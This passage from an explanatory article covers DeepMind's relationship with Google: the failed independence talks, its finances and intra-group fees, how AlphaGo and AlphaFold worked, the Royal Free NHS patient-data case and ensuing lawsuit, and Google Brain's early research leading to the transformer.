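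The contracts and the intellectual property gave Alphabet less power than the table may suggest. In English law an employer normally owns what its staff invent or write as part of their job, so researchers who left would have had to leave their code behind, but they could have written it again. A contract can also keep a departing employee from joining a competitor, but courts enforce such clauses only if they are reasonable and last for a limited time. Hodson argued that Google would rather have DeepMind's researchers working for it at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple. That was a good reason for Google to treat DeepMind generously, as it did for years, but not a strong enough reason to give the laboratory away, because most of the researchers had no plans to leave.

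DeepMind also could not easily use its reputation, because the talks were secret until they had failed. If Hassabis had told the public that Google was breaking a promise about a very powerful technology, he might have won support from governments and the press. But he would have damaged his relationship with the company that paid for his research, and he would have had to explain why he kept working there.

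### Why Google kept control

The most common explanation is that AI became too important to Google's business. The timing fits well enough, since Pichai began saying in 2016 that computing was moving to an "AI first" world, and Google withdrew its offer in November of that year. But DeepMind contributed little to Google's products at the time. Its best-known work for the company was on cooling data centres, while Google Brain supplied much more of the AI in Google's products. Google could have managed without DeepMind's work in 2016, but losing what DeepMind might invent later would have been a much bigger risk, particularly if another company ended up funding it. AlphaGo therefore strengthened DeepMind's case for special treatment and gave Google more to lose by letting it go.

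Olson put more weight on Larry Page. She told Keen On America that Page and Hassabis had a special bond, and that DeepMind enjoyed a lot of freedom because Page trusted Hassabis. Hassabis lost that link as Page withdrew and, in December 2019, handed Alphabet to Pichai. This may help to explain why the talks ended for good in 2021, but not the reversal in 2018, when Page was still chief executive of Alphabet. He then had authority over both Drummond and Pichai, and he and Brin held enough votes to choose the board. He could have insisted on independence for DeepMind, so either he agreed with his managers or he did not care enough to overrule them. His sympathy protected DeepMind's research budget, but it gave DeepMind no rights that would last after he left.

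A more important reason is that the founders' threat to leave was weak. Hassabis wanted to be the first to build AGI, and leaving would have set him back years, as Google could see. Delay also favoured Google, which kept full ownership while the two sides negotiated. Meanwhile DeepMind grew larger and more expensive, so each year outsiders would have needed more money to fund its independence. The founders' best chance came in 2016, before Google withdrew its offer. After that, they were asking Alphabet to give up control voluntarily and had little to offer in return except continued work, which Alphabet was going to get anyway.

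Olson argues more broadly that both DeepMind and OpenAI started with humanitarian goals and ended up strengthening the largest technology companies, because building AGI cost more than anyone else could pay. She does not think the founders acted in bad faith. On this view, DeepMind would have lost much of its freedom even if Project Mario had succeeded, because its growing need for chips would have forced it back to a company like Google. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is the best evidence that a lab could have kept some independence. It has stayed a separate company with unusual rules on who elects its directors, though Google and Amazon are among its investors. A DeepMind with Google as its main customer and minority shareholder might have ended up in a similar position.

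### Was Google wrong?

Google had a strong case for refusing. The founders had sold the company freely, and some had become rich. Google had covered DeepMind's losses for years without demanding much in return, and Olson agreed that in the early years it had left DeepMind alone to do its research. A company limited by guarantee would have moved control from Alphabet's directors, who answer to shareholders and regulators, to a small group of members who answered to almost nobody. The concern about a single company controlling AGI also applies to a single laboratory. The founders answered that independent members would share the power, but they had not shown that they could find people who were both well informed and disinterested.

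DeepMind's case rests on what Google had promised. Olson put the Facebook offer that the founders turned down at $800 million, against $650 million from Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. If those figures are right, the founders and their investors gave up $150 million partly for a safeguard that they never received. Google had also proposed the spin-out, so DeepMind's demand was hardly eccentric. The argument that Google had spent too much to let DeepMind go becomes stronger as the laboratory becomes more successful, so a safeguard that Google can refuse on those grounds will be weakest when the technology is most powerful.

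Both sides could have accepted a narrower arrangement in which Google kept DeepMind and its inventions but gave an independent board a binding vote on a few matters, such as military use or the release of a system that failed its safety tests. Nothing on record shows whether anyone proposed this. Instead, DeepMind's freedom in day-to-day research depended on Google's managers, and Pichai merged the lab with Google Brain two years after the talks ended.

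The dispute over that freedom has continued. After Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, several engineers said they feared that the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down and that power was moving from London to Mountain View, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and the laboratory kept its research autonomy. If the engineers are right, they have no contract or board seat to rely on, because Project Mario failed.

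## What did Google get for the money it spent on DeepMind?

When Google refused to let DeepMind go, it pointed to how much it had already spent. DeepMind's costs came to about £4.9 billion from 2015 to 2022, the last full year before the merger, on top of a purchase price of roughly £400 million. Alphabet paid nearly all of this. In return it got AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are two of the best-known achievements in AI, along with some useful work for Google's products and a large group of researchers whom its rivals would have liked to hire. DeepMind brought in very little money from outside customers.

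### DeepMind's accounts

The London company has to file accounts every year. In 2013, its last year of independence, DeepMind lost £6.6 million and had £32 million in cash, enough for nearly five years at that rate. This supports Hodson's view that Hassabis did not have to sell. Costs rose quickly after the sale. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2017) covers 2015 and 2016, and later filings cover the following years.

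| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Costs (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 54 | −54 |
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | −124 |
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | −282 |
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

The last column is the result after interest and tax, except for 2015 and 2016, where it is revenue minus costs. The table stops at 2024. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives 30 September as the deadline for the previous year's accounts, so the 2025 accounts were due in September 2026. From 2023 the figures cover only part of the merged laboratory, because the former Google Brain staff in California work for other companies in the group.

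DeepMind's revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, so its fast growth does not reflect sales to outside customers. According to DeepMind, the fees these companies pay include a margin on top of its costs. Revenue exceeded costs by about 6% in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The larger margin in 2024 is why profit rose by £61 million that year although revenue fell by £202 million.

### How a loss became a profit

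DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, after a loss of £477 million the year before. Its costs went up that year, so the improvement came entirely from the fee:

- 2019: £266 million in fees − £717 million in costs = −£451 million
- 2020: £826 million in fees − £780 million in costs = £46 million
- 2020 at the 2019 fee: £266 million − £780 million = −£514 million

Interest and tax explain most of the remaining difference from the table. The other Alphabet companies paid DeepMind £560 million more than in 2019, and it reported a profit without selling anything more to the public. If they had paid the same amount as in 2019, DeepMind would have reported its largest loss ever.

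The fee did not make Alphabet as a whole any richer. The Alphabet company that paid it recorded a cost, DeepMind recorded the same amount as income, and the two cancelled out in Alphabet's combined accounts. Alphabet still bore the £780 million that DeepMind had spent, mostly on people.

ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported a suggestion that creative accounting explained the jump in revenue. However, companies in the same group commonly charge each other for work, and tax authorities generally expect them to charge what unrelated companies would. A subsidiary's profit under this arrangement is almost no evidence of whether its research pays for itself. OpenAI has the same arrangement in London. *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, put the British subsidiary's 2025 profit at £20.3 million after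 tax, while OpenAI as a whole spent about $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion.

DeepMind's transfer of its intellectual property to another Alphabet company in 2019 probably explains the timing. A laboratory that owns its inventions can reasonably make losses while it waits for them to earn money, but one that has given them up is a contractor, and contractors expect to be paid for their work plus a margin. The transfer also weakened DeepMind's position in the continuing talks on independence, because the company its founders hoped to free no longer owned the inventions. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) argued that if DeepMind had become profitable, it had done so in a way that tied it to Google's products and business model.

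### The loan Google wrote off

Before the fees rose, Alphabet lent DeepMind the money to cover its losses. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2019 (DeepMind, 2020), Google Ireland Holdings, another company in the group, waived repayment of the loans and the interest on them that year. BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) put the sum at £1.1 billion.

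The write-off gave DeepMind no new money. It had already spent the loans, and Alphabet was accepting that it would not get them back. DeepMind's balance sheet for 2024 still includes a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million, which matches the waived debt. Later, in 2023, DeepMind paid its parent a dividend of £175 million, more than its profit for the year, though that profit had come from Alphabet.

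The accounts are a poor guide to the full cost of the research. At the end of 2024 DeepMind's only physical assets were furniture and fittings worth £176,000, so the chips that trained its models belonged to other companies in the group. The notes to the accounts don't list computing power separately. The accounts also leave out any benefit that Google's other businesses gained from DeepMind's work.

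### Attempts to earn money

Google got some real benefit from DeepMind. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* mentioned one project to cut electricity use at Google's data centres and another to give Google Assistant a more natural voice.

Data centres use a lot of power to keep their computers cool. DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from temperature, power and pump sensors to predict how changing the settings would affect energy use, then chose the settings with the best forecast. In 2016 it reported cutting the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, and the overhead, meaning all the energy a building uses apart from its computers, by 15%. Google used about 6 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, roughly a tenth of it on overhead. If it paid $70 per megawatt-hour, cutting overhead by 15% at all its data centres would have saved about $6 million a year. DeepMind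 cost £164 million in 2016, so it would have needed many more successes of this size to cover that.

WaveNet, DeepMind's speech system, was more visible to the public. Older systems joined fragments of recorded speech, so they sounded choppy. WaveNet built the sound wave from scratch, predicting each of at least 16,000 points per second from the points before it. The first version was far too slow for a phone assistant. DeepMind made it about 1,000 times faster, and Google began using it in Google Assistant in 2017. Google's cloud business later sold WaveNet voices to other companies, which paid Google for DeepMind's technology.

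DeepMind also formed a team to work on financial trading, which would have brought in money from outside the group, but the team later disbanded. Trading has a clear score, as Go does, but a program can learn Go by playing itself millions of times under fixed rules at little risk. A market has only one history to learn from, and other traders react to any strategy that works. Google took over the health division, which supplied software to hospitals, in September 2019, ten months after announcing the move.

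### How AlphaGo worked

Go was a more suitable problem. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a computer can examine only a tiny share of the possible continuations. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. A chess program can get a rough idea by counting the pieces, but a Go player may have to judge whether a group of stones will survive the next 50 moves.

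AlphaGo used one neural network, the policy network, to suggest promising moves and another, the value network, to judge positions. A search procedure combined the two.

1. The researchers trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. For each position, it gave every legal move a probability that an expert would choose it. In positions it had not seen before, its first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time.
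2. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the moves from games it won more likely and those from games it lost less likely.
3. The researchers used positions from these self-played games to train the value network. It looked at a position and produced a single number, an estimate of who would win from there.
4. During a match, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations. It went through the tree many thousands of times, at each point following the move with the highest score.
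5. When it reached a new position, it combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. It then updated the average for every move that had led there.
6. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

The score in the fourth step was, leaving out a scaling factor:

score = average result so far + (policy network's probability ÷ (1 + number of times tried))

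Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of 0.4. The second part of the move's score is 0.4 before AlphaGo has tried it, and 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04 after nine tries. The search therefore begins with moves that a good human player would consider, but the results matter more as it goes on, and it soon stops trying a natural-looking move that keeps leading to bad positions.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it made a move that its policy network estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000. Its search had found that the move worked anyway, and professional commentators who at first took it for a mistake came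 to admire it. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own, when AlphaGo misjudged the position for several turns, which showed that its judgement could still fail in positions unlike those it had learned from.

AlphaGo benefited from Google's ownership because it ran on 48 of Google's TPUs during the match. The match made no money beyond its $1 million prize, which DeepMind gave to charity.

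### How AlphaFold worked

DeepMind started work on proteins in 2016. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. For decades they had tried to calculate the shape from the order.

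AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded in 2020, also used the evolutionary record. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a matching change in the other to keep the protein working. Paired changes across species therefore suggest that the two amino acids are close in the folded protein.

1. AlphaFold searched public databases for similar proteins in other species and lined up their amino acids in rows, one protein to a row. Biologists call this a multiple sequence alignment.
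2. It built a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, to hold what it inferred about the distance and relationship between them.
3. A neural network with 48 blocks passed information back and forth between the tables. It also compared pairs in threes. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so the network could correct estimates that did not fit together.
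4. Another part of the network treated each amino acid as a small rigid piece in space. It moved and turned the pieces until they formed a structure, then gave the position of every heavy atom, meaning every atom except hydrogen.
5. AlphaFold fed the result back through the network several times to refine it, and gave each part of the structure a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The researchers trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories around the world had worked out over half a century and placed in a public database. Governments and charities had paid for most of that work, and AlphaFold could not have existed without it.

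CASP, a contest held every two years, tests predictions of protein shapes. The organisers give each team the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. They score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to how many amino acids lie close to their true positions, and a score of about 90 is considered comparable with laboratory results. The first AlphaFold won in 2018, with the best prediction for 25 of 43 proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. Its typical error was about the width of an atom, roughly a third of the next best team's. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the judges, said that the problem had been "largely solved".

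That was fair for the contest's problem, which was mostly to predict the shape of a single protein chain. Proteins also move and bind to other molecules, and some have no fixed shape until they bind. AlphaFold 2 was much less informative about this behavior, which matters a great deal in drug design. Its predicted structures can also be wrong, so researchers still check the important ones in a laboratory.

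In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted structures for nearly every human protein. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million structures, covering almost every known protein. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the Nobel Prize in chemistry. David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins.

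### Was prestige science a good strategy?

DeepMind brought Google researchers and prestige that it could not easily have bought, even though DeepMind gave away its best-known work or used it to win at Go. By 2020 DeepMind had published more than 1,000 papers, thirteen of them in the prestigious journals *Nature* and *Science*. Researchers who might have stayed at a university could do ambitious work at DeepMind and still publish it.

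ITPro reported that DeepMind employed more than 1,000 people and that many of its leading researchers earned £1 million a year or more. Pay for such researchers has since risen. OpenAI's London staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, nearly two-thirds of it in shares, according to Világgazdaság. Google built its team before competition for researchers became this intense.

Prestige also protected researchers from product work. Axios reported Mallaby's view that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue discoveries without worrying as much about revenue. AlphaGo's 2016 victory gave Google a reason to keep funding DeepMind, and AlphaFold gave it another. But the number of stories mentioning DeepMind in news databases fell from 1,842 in 2016 to 1,363 in 2019, when its losses were at their highest.

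Critics thought the money could have been better spent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, argued in Wired in 2019 that DeepMind had relied too much on reinforcement learning. Its programs learned one game extremely well but could transfer little of that skill to a slightly different one. His criticism had merit, since the next major advance came from language models, where OpenAI moved faster than either of Google's laboratories. But reinforcement learning later became an important part of training those models, so DeepMind's experience with it proved useful. AlphaFold, which did not rely on reinforcement learning, showed that the laboratory was less committed to one method than he feared.

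Alphabet could easily afford DeepMind, whose costs in 2019 were less than 4% of the $26 billion Alphabet spent on research and development that year. The money kept a leading group of AI researchers together, and away from Google's competitors, until Google badly needed them. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis" had hit back, with a Gemini model that pushed OpenAI into a "code red" at the end of 2025. Gemini also owes much to Google Brain's people and Google's chips, so nobody can say how much of the return came from DeepMind. But even a small share of it would probably be worth more than the £4.9 billion.

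The public benefited too, because biologists everywhere can use AlphaFold's predictions for free. A company under more pressure to earn money might have kept them secret.

### The science today

Alphabet now pursues the commercial side of this work through Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery company. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which paid $82.5 million upfront and promised up to nearly $3 billion more if the research met its targets. Most drug candidates fail in human trials, so Isomorphic may never receive much of the larger sum. In 2025 it raised $600 million in a round led by the American investment firm Thrive Capital. Alphabet let this small offshoot of DeepMind take outside investors after refusing to let DeepMind become independent. Alphabet will report any money Isomorphic makes from AlphaFold's successors under Other Bets, not in DeepMind's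 accounts.

The balance inside Google DeepMind has shifted towards products. Insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting on the August 2026 reshuffle, described a move from London's culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products. Google has an obvious reason for this, since Gemini now has to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models every few months.

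Press reports in 2026 also said that Google DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team, and Jumper has left. Some of the work can continue as team members join other projects, and scientists can still use the database, but future improvements may be less widely available. DeepMind had good reasons to give AlphaFold 2 away, since it wanted scientific recognition and had no drug business of its own. But Isomorphic has to earn money from its models, and its partners are paying partly for an advantage over other drug companies.

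## What went wrong when DeepMind handled NHS patient records?

Several years before Isomorphic Labs was founded, DeepMind tried to enter medicine by supplying software to the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's publicly funded health system. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors of kidney trouble. To build and test it, DeepMind received identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust, and nobody had told the patients. In 2017, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law.

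### The app and the agreement

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 15% of adults admitted to British hospitals. Doctors detect it with a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In 2014 the NHS issued a standard algorithm that flags a worrying rise in a patient's creatinine. But doctors at the Royal Free Hospital in north London usually read results in batches at the end of the working day, and laboratory staff telephoned the wards about abnormal ones.

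Streams ran the NHS algorithm on every result as it arrived. It sent an alert to the iPhones of kidney specialists, along with a graph of earlier results and the patient's medical history. The app used no machine learning. Julia Powles, a law researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, who had broken the story as a New Scientist journalist, wrote in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017) that neither side had adequately explained why an AI company was a good choice to build the app.

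Doctors from the Royal Free approached DeepMind in July 2015. On 29 September the hospital's trust, which runs three hospitals, signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK Limited. According to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), the trust handed over five years of records in October, and a live feed then ran until September 2017. The records came from messages that hospital computers produced each time staff admitted or discharged a patient, ordered a test or received a result. Some messages included doctors' notes. The records covered every blood test from those five years and conditions unrelated to kidneys, such as broken bones. *Private by default*, a 2025 law article, quotes Hodson's report that they would also reveal HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions.

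The agreement allowed much more than a kidney app. Google could use the records to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and a platform called Patient Rescue, which would offer data analysis to hospitals. The agreement didn't rule out AI or require Google to keep the records separate from its other data. DeepMind publicly promised that the records "will never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", but Powles and Hodson found little or no legal backing for the promise.

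Other documents from the time suggest the same wider ambition. In October 2015 Google and DeepMind sought ethics approval for a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and other deterioration. They got it, but later told the court they had not pursued the project. In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust signed a non-binding memorandum about tools to predict deaths and readmissions and to manage beds. In September 2016 Suleyman, who led the health work, said DeepMind had launched its first outward-facing business. An independent DeepMind would have needed income from this kind of business.

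DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without saying how many patient records it held. The public learned the number from New Scientist on 29 April. By then the trust had consulted neither the data protection regulator nor the body that can approve the sharing of health records without consent. It started its privacy assessment nine days after signing the agreement. DeepMind also began live tests of Streams before registering it as a medical device, and stopped using the app for several months in 2016 to correct this.

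### The argument over direct care

In England a hospital normally needs a patient's consent before it passes an identifiable record to an outside company. Staff who treat the same patient can share the record without asking each time, because the law assumes that someone who seeks treatment agrees to this. This is called implied consent for direct care. The trust neither asked its patients for consent nor applied for an exemption under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, so direct care was the only justification left.

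The trust argued that any patient might develop kidney injury, so Streams needed everyone's history in advance. This argument has some practical force, since detecting a rise in creatinine requires earlier results for comparison. But the trust itself estimated that the condition affected about one in six inpatients, and the records included people who had never had the blood test, had finished their treatment or had died. Powles and Hodson pointed out that the same reasoning would let DeepMind hold every NHS patient's records in case they someday needed Streams.

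Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the government on the confidentiality of health records, also rejected the argument. In October 2016 she told the data protection regulator that the trust had only tested a prototype, so no doctor had yet used Streams to care for anyone (National Data Guardian, 2016). In December she argued more broadly, in a letter to the trust titled *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), that developing new technology was not direct care, even if the finished product would provide it. She also thought that patients would not reasonably have expected Google's company to receive their records.

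The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had been investigating since 2016. The campaign group medConfidential said in *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) that it had complained to the office in June 2016. On 3 July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, ruled that the trust had breached four data protection principles, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the tests. She did not fine the trust. A fine would have required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman doubted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) that this one qualified. Instead the trust had to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit.

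Denham ruled against the trust rather than DeepMind because the law placed most duties on the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A data processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The agreement made the trust the controller and DeepMind the processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind could be seen as a joint controller, because it had so much discretion over the records and no written duty to act only on the trust's orders. On that view, DeepMind would have shared the liability.

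DeepMind relied on the distinction in its defence. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the trust had stayed in control, that nobody had raised problems with data security, and that Streams was saving nurses up to two hours a day. But they accepted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data and had treated Streams as a tool for clinicians without making it accountable to patients. They wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." DeepMind had already replaced the agreement with a more detailed one in November 2016, and it published its later NHS contracts. For research projects with other hospitals, it took anonymised data and obtained approval first, which suggests it was able to work within the rules.

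The legal question of whether testing Streams counted as direct care never got a clear answer. In May 2018 the law firm that carried out the trust's audit concluded that it could, but Caldicott's office disagreed. In 2023 a High Court judge held that "some, but by no means all" of the disputed uses counted as direct care.

### Did Streams help patients?

Researchers from University College London, the trust and DeepMind studied the Streams app after the Royal Free Hospital introduced it fully in May 2017. They compared the next 18 weeks with the period from May 2016 to January 2017. They used Barnet, another of the trust's hospitals, as a control because it did not have the app. The main test was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its usual level by discharge. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery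 and colleagues, 2019) covers emergency patients, and *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) covers people who developed acute kidney injury in hospital.

| Measure | Change at the Royal Free | Comparison with Barnet |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery, emergency patients | Odds ratio 1.03 (range 0.56 to 1.87) | No significant difference |
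| Kidney recovery, other inpatients | Odds ratio 1.00 (range 0.58 to 1.71) | No significant difference |
| Cases that doctors missed, emergency patients | Fell from 12.4% to 3.3% | Not measured at Barnet |
| Cardiac arrests, whole hospital | Odds ratio 0.55 (range 0.38 to 0.76) | No significant difference |
| Average cost of an inpatient stay | Fell from £12,177 to £9,853 | Fell by £2,123 more than at Barnet |

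An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the range shows the values that fit the data reasonably well. Streams did not measurably improve recovery, but the ranges are wide enough to include a moderate benefit or harm. Doctors missed far fewer cases, 8 out of 242 compared with 33 out of 266, and a specialist typically looked at an emergency alert within 12 minutes. Without figures from Barnet, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in missed cases was due to Streams.

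The savings leave out the price of the technology, and the researchers estimated that Streams would save money only if it cost less than about £1,600 per patient stay. The hospital had introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol with the app, so the study evaluated all three together. The evaluation was not fully independent, because Suleyman and other DeepMind staff were among the authors, although an independent committee reviewed the analyses. The researchers called for longer trials at more hospitals. On this evidence, Streams was a useful alert system whose effect on patients' health was unproven, which makes it harder to argue that the benefits excused the way DeepMind got the data.

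### The panel DeepMind created and closed

DeepMind Health also had outside reviewers. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists nine, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired it. The panel met four times a year to examine data agreements, security and products, and published a report each year. According to Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted by the Science Media Centre, the panel had its own budget and unrestricted access, and its members signed no non-disclosure agreements. The panel was an improvement on Google's ethics board, which was secret.

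Suleyman and King said DeepMind had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The panel said it was announced in February 2016, two months before the New Scientist story, while the Science Media Centre said the invitations went out in June. DeepMind already had the records by February.

The panel's first report came out two days after Denham's ruling. As far as its members could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google, but they warned that the public might never believe this, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). A year later they asked DeepMind to explain how it planned to make money, because they were concerned that it might one day use its access to data to earn monopoly profits for Alphabet. Huppert wrote that a company so close to Google had to be better than "good enough", as reported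 in BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). In King's *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, DeepMind's health lead praised the panel as "pioneering oversight".

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, which they said could take the app to far more patients. DeepMind said the panel would close because it had been a governance structure for a British company and was unlikely to suit a global effort. That is a fair reason to redesign the panel but a weak one for closing it. The panel's members had worried most about DeepMind's closeness to Google, so patients lost their reviewers just as that concern became most pressing.

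Powles called the move "an atrocious breach of trust" in DOTmed's *Google has reabsorbed DeepMind*, because DeepMind had said it would never connect Streams with Google. Even if the hospitals' records had stayed separate from people's Google accounts, DeepMind would have kept only part of its pledge, because it had also promised not to associate the records with Google products, and Streams was about to become one.

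The panel could inspect and criticise, and did, but it could not block a contract or a data transfer, and DeepMind could close it without anyone's consent. DeepMind could have made the panel harder to close by writing into its hospital contracts that the hospitals had to agree. Outsiders had forced the main changes. A journalist revealed the scale of the data transfer, campaigners complained, and a regulator with legal powers made the trust change its practices.

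The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney alerts in about November 2019, soon after Google completed the takeover, and had stopped using the app entirely by 31 January 2023.

### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. English law allows one person to sue on behalf of many others without their signing up, but only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. He first relied on data protection law, but in 2021 the Supreme Court decided in *Lloyd v Google*, a case about tracking iPhone users, that people could not win compensation under that law just for losing control of their data. Each person would have to prove financial loss or distress. Prismall dropped his claim and brought a new one for misuse of private information.

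His lawyers asked only for the minimum that every patient would be owed, to avoid assessing 1.6 million people one by one. The court therefore had to consider a hypothetical patient with the weakest case, who had visited a hospital once for something minor, had not been upset by the transfer and had already made the visit public. If that patient would lose, the whole claim would fail. The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 11 December 2024.

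Prismall argued that anything a patient tells a doctor is private, however trivial, and stays private even if the patient also discusses it elsewhere. Sharp and colleagues agreed that medical records are normally private, but wrote that misuse of private information has to be serious enough to count, which depends on the circumstances. For example, they wrote, someone who posts on social media about going to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learning that it was only bruised and getting a painkiller could not reasonably expect the same facts to be private in a medical record. On this reasoning, a company that takes more people's records is harder to sue in a single claim, because a larger group is more likely to include someone like that.

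The judges criticised Google's lawyers for citing a newspaper interview in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The lawyers had used it to show that patients sometimes publicise their treatment. The judges called this use of a patient's altruism "not an attractive one", given that Google had taken the records for its own commercial purposes without consent. They also stressed that they had not decided whether individual patients had valid claims. Few patients are likely to sue, since a lawsuit over one person's records could easily cost more than it would win. English law also normally allows six years to bring such a claim, and the data feed had ended more than seven years before the judgment.

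## Why did Google invent the transformer but not launch the first popular chatbot?

While DeepMind was working with hospitals, Google Brain did the research that led to today's chatbots. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and by 2020 Google had a chatbot that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. But Google's managers repeatedly refused to release it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT became the first chatbot with a mass audience in November 2022. The managers' worries about safety, false answers and Google's reputation explain the refusals better than a fear of losing search advertising, which mattered more after ChatGPT's release.

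### Google Brain's early work

Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado started Google Brain in 2011 on the idea that neural networks would work much better if they were much larger. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) described a network with a billion adjustable connections, when other large networks had about 10 million. The researchers, including Ng, Dean and Corrado, trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. They used ten million images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a still from a different YouTube video.

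The network learned to rebuild each image from an internal description of it, so nobody had to label the images. The researchers then showed it labelled pictures and looked for single units that responded to particular things. The best unit for cats, the famous cat detector, told cat faces from other images with 74.8% accuracy, a modest improvement on the 64.8% that answering "not a cat" every time would have scored. The best unit for human faces reached 81.7%.

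The network was more impressive as a starting point for other work. After further training on labelled images, it sorted pictures into 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. This supported the founders' idea about size. Few organisations outside Google had 1,000 machines to spare for one experiment. Geoffrey Hinton joined Google Brain in 2013, after the auction that had persuaded Hassabis that DeepMind could not stay independent.

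The team needed software to spread one network over many computers. Its first system, DistBelief, ran five copies of the network at once, each split across 169 machines and working on a different part of the data. The copies regularly sent corrections to a central store of weights and fetched the updated weights. TensorFlow succeeded DistBelief, and researchers outside Google soon used it widely.

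Translation was the team's most visible success. Google Translate had worked phrase by phrase, which often produced clumsy sentences. In September 2016 Google began replacing this system with a neural network that processed whole sentences and made about 60% fewer errors in Google's own tests. But the network was slow and expensive to train, and efforts to solve that problem led to the transformer.

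### How the transformer works

The earlier translation system was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. It cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it cannot make full use of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the first word must also survive every later update to be useful at the end of a long sentence.

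In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrent part and relied on attention, a calculation that lets a transformer compare words directly and in parallel. All eight researchers later left Google.

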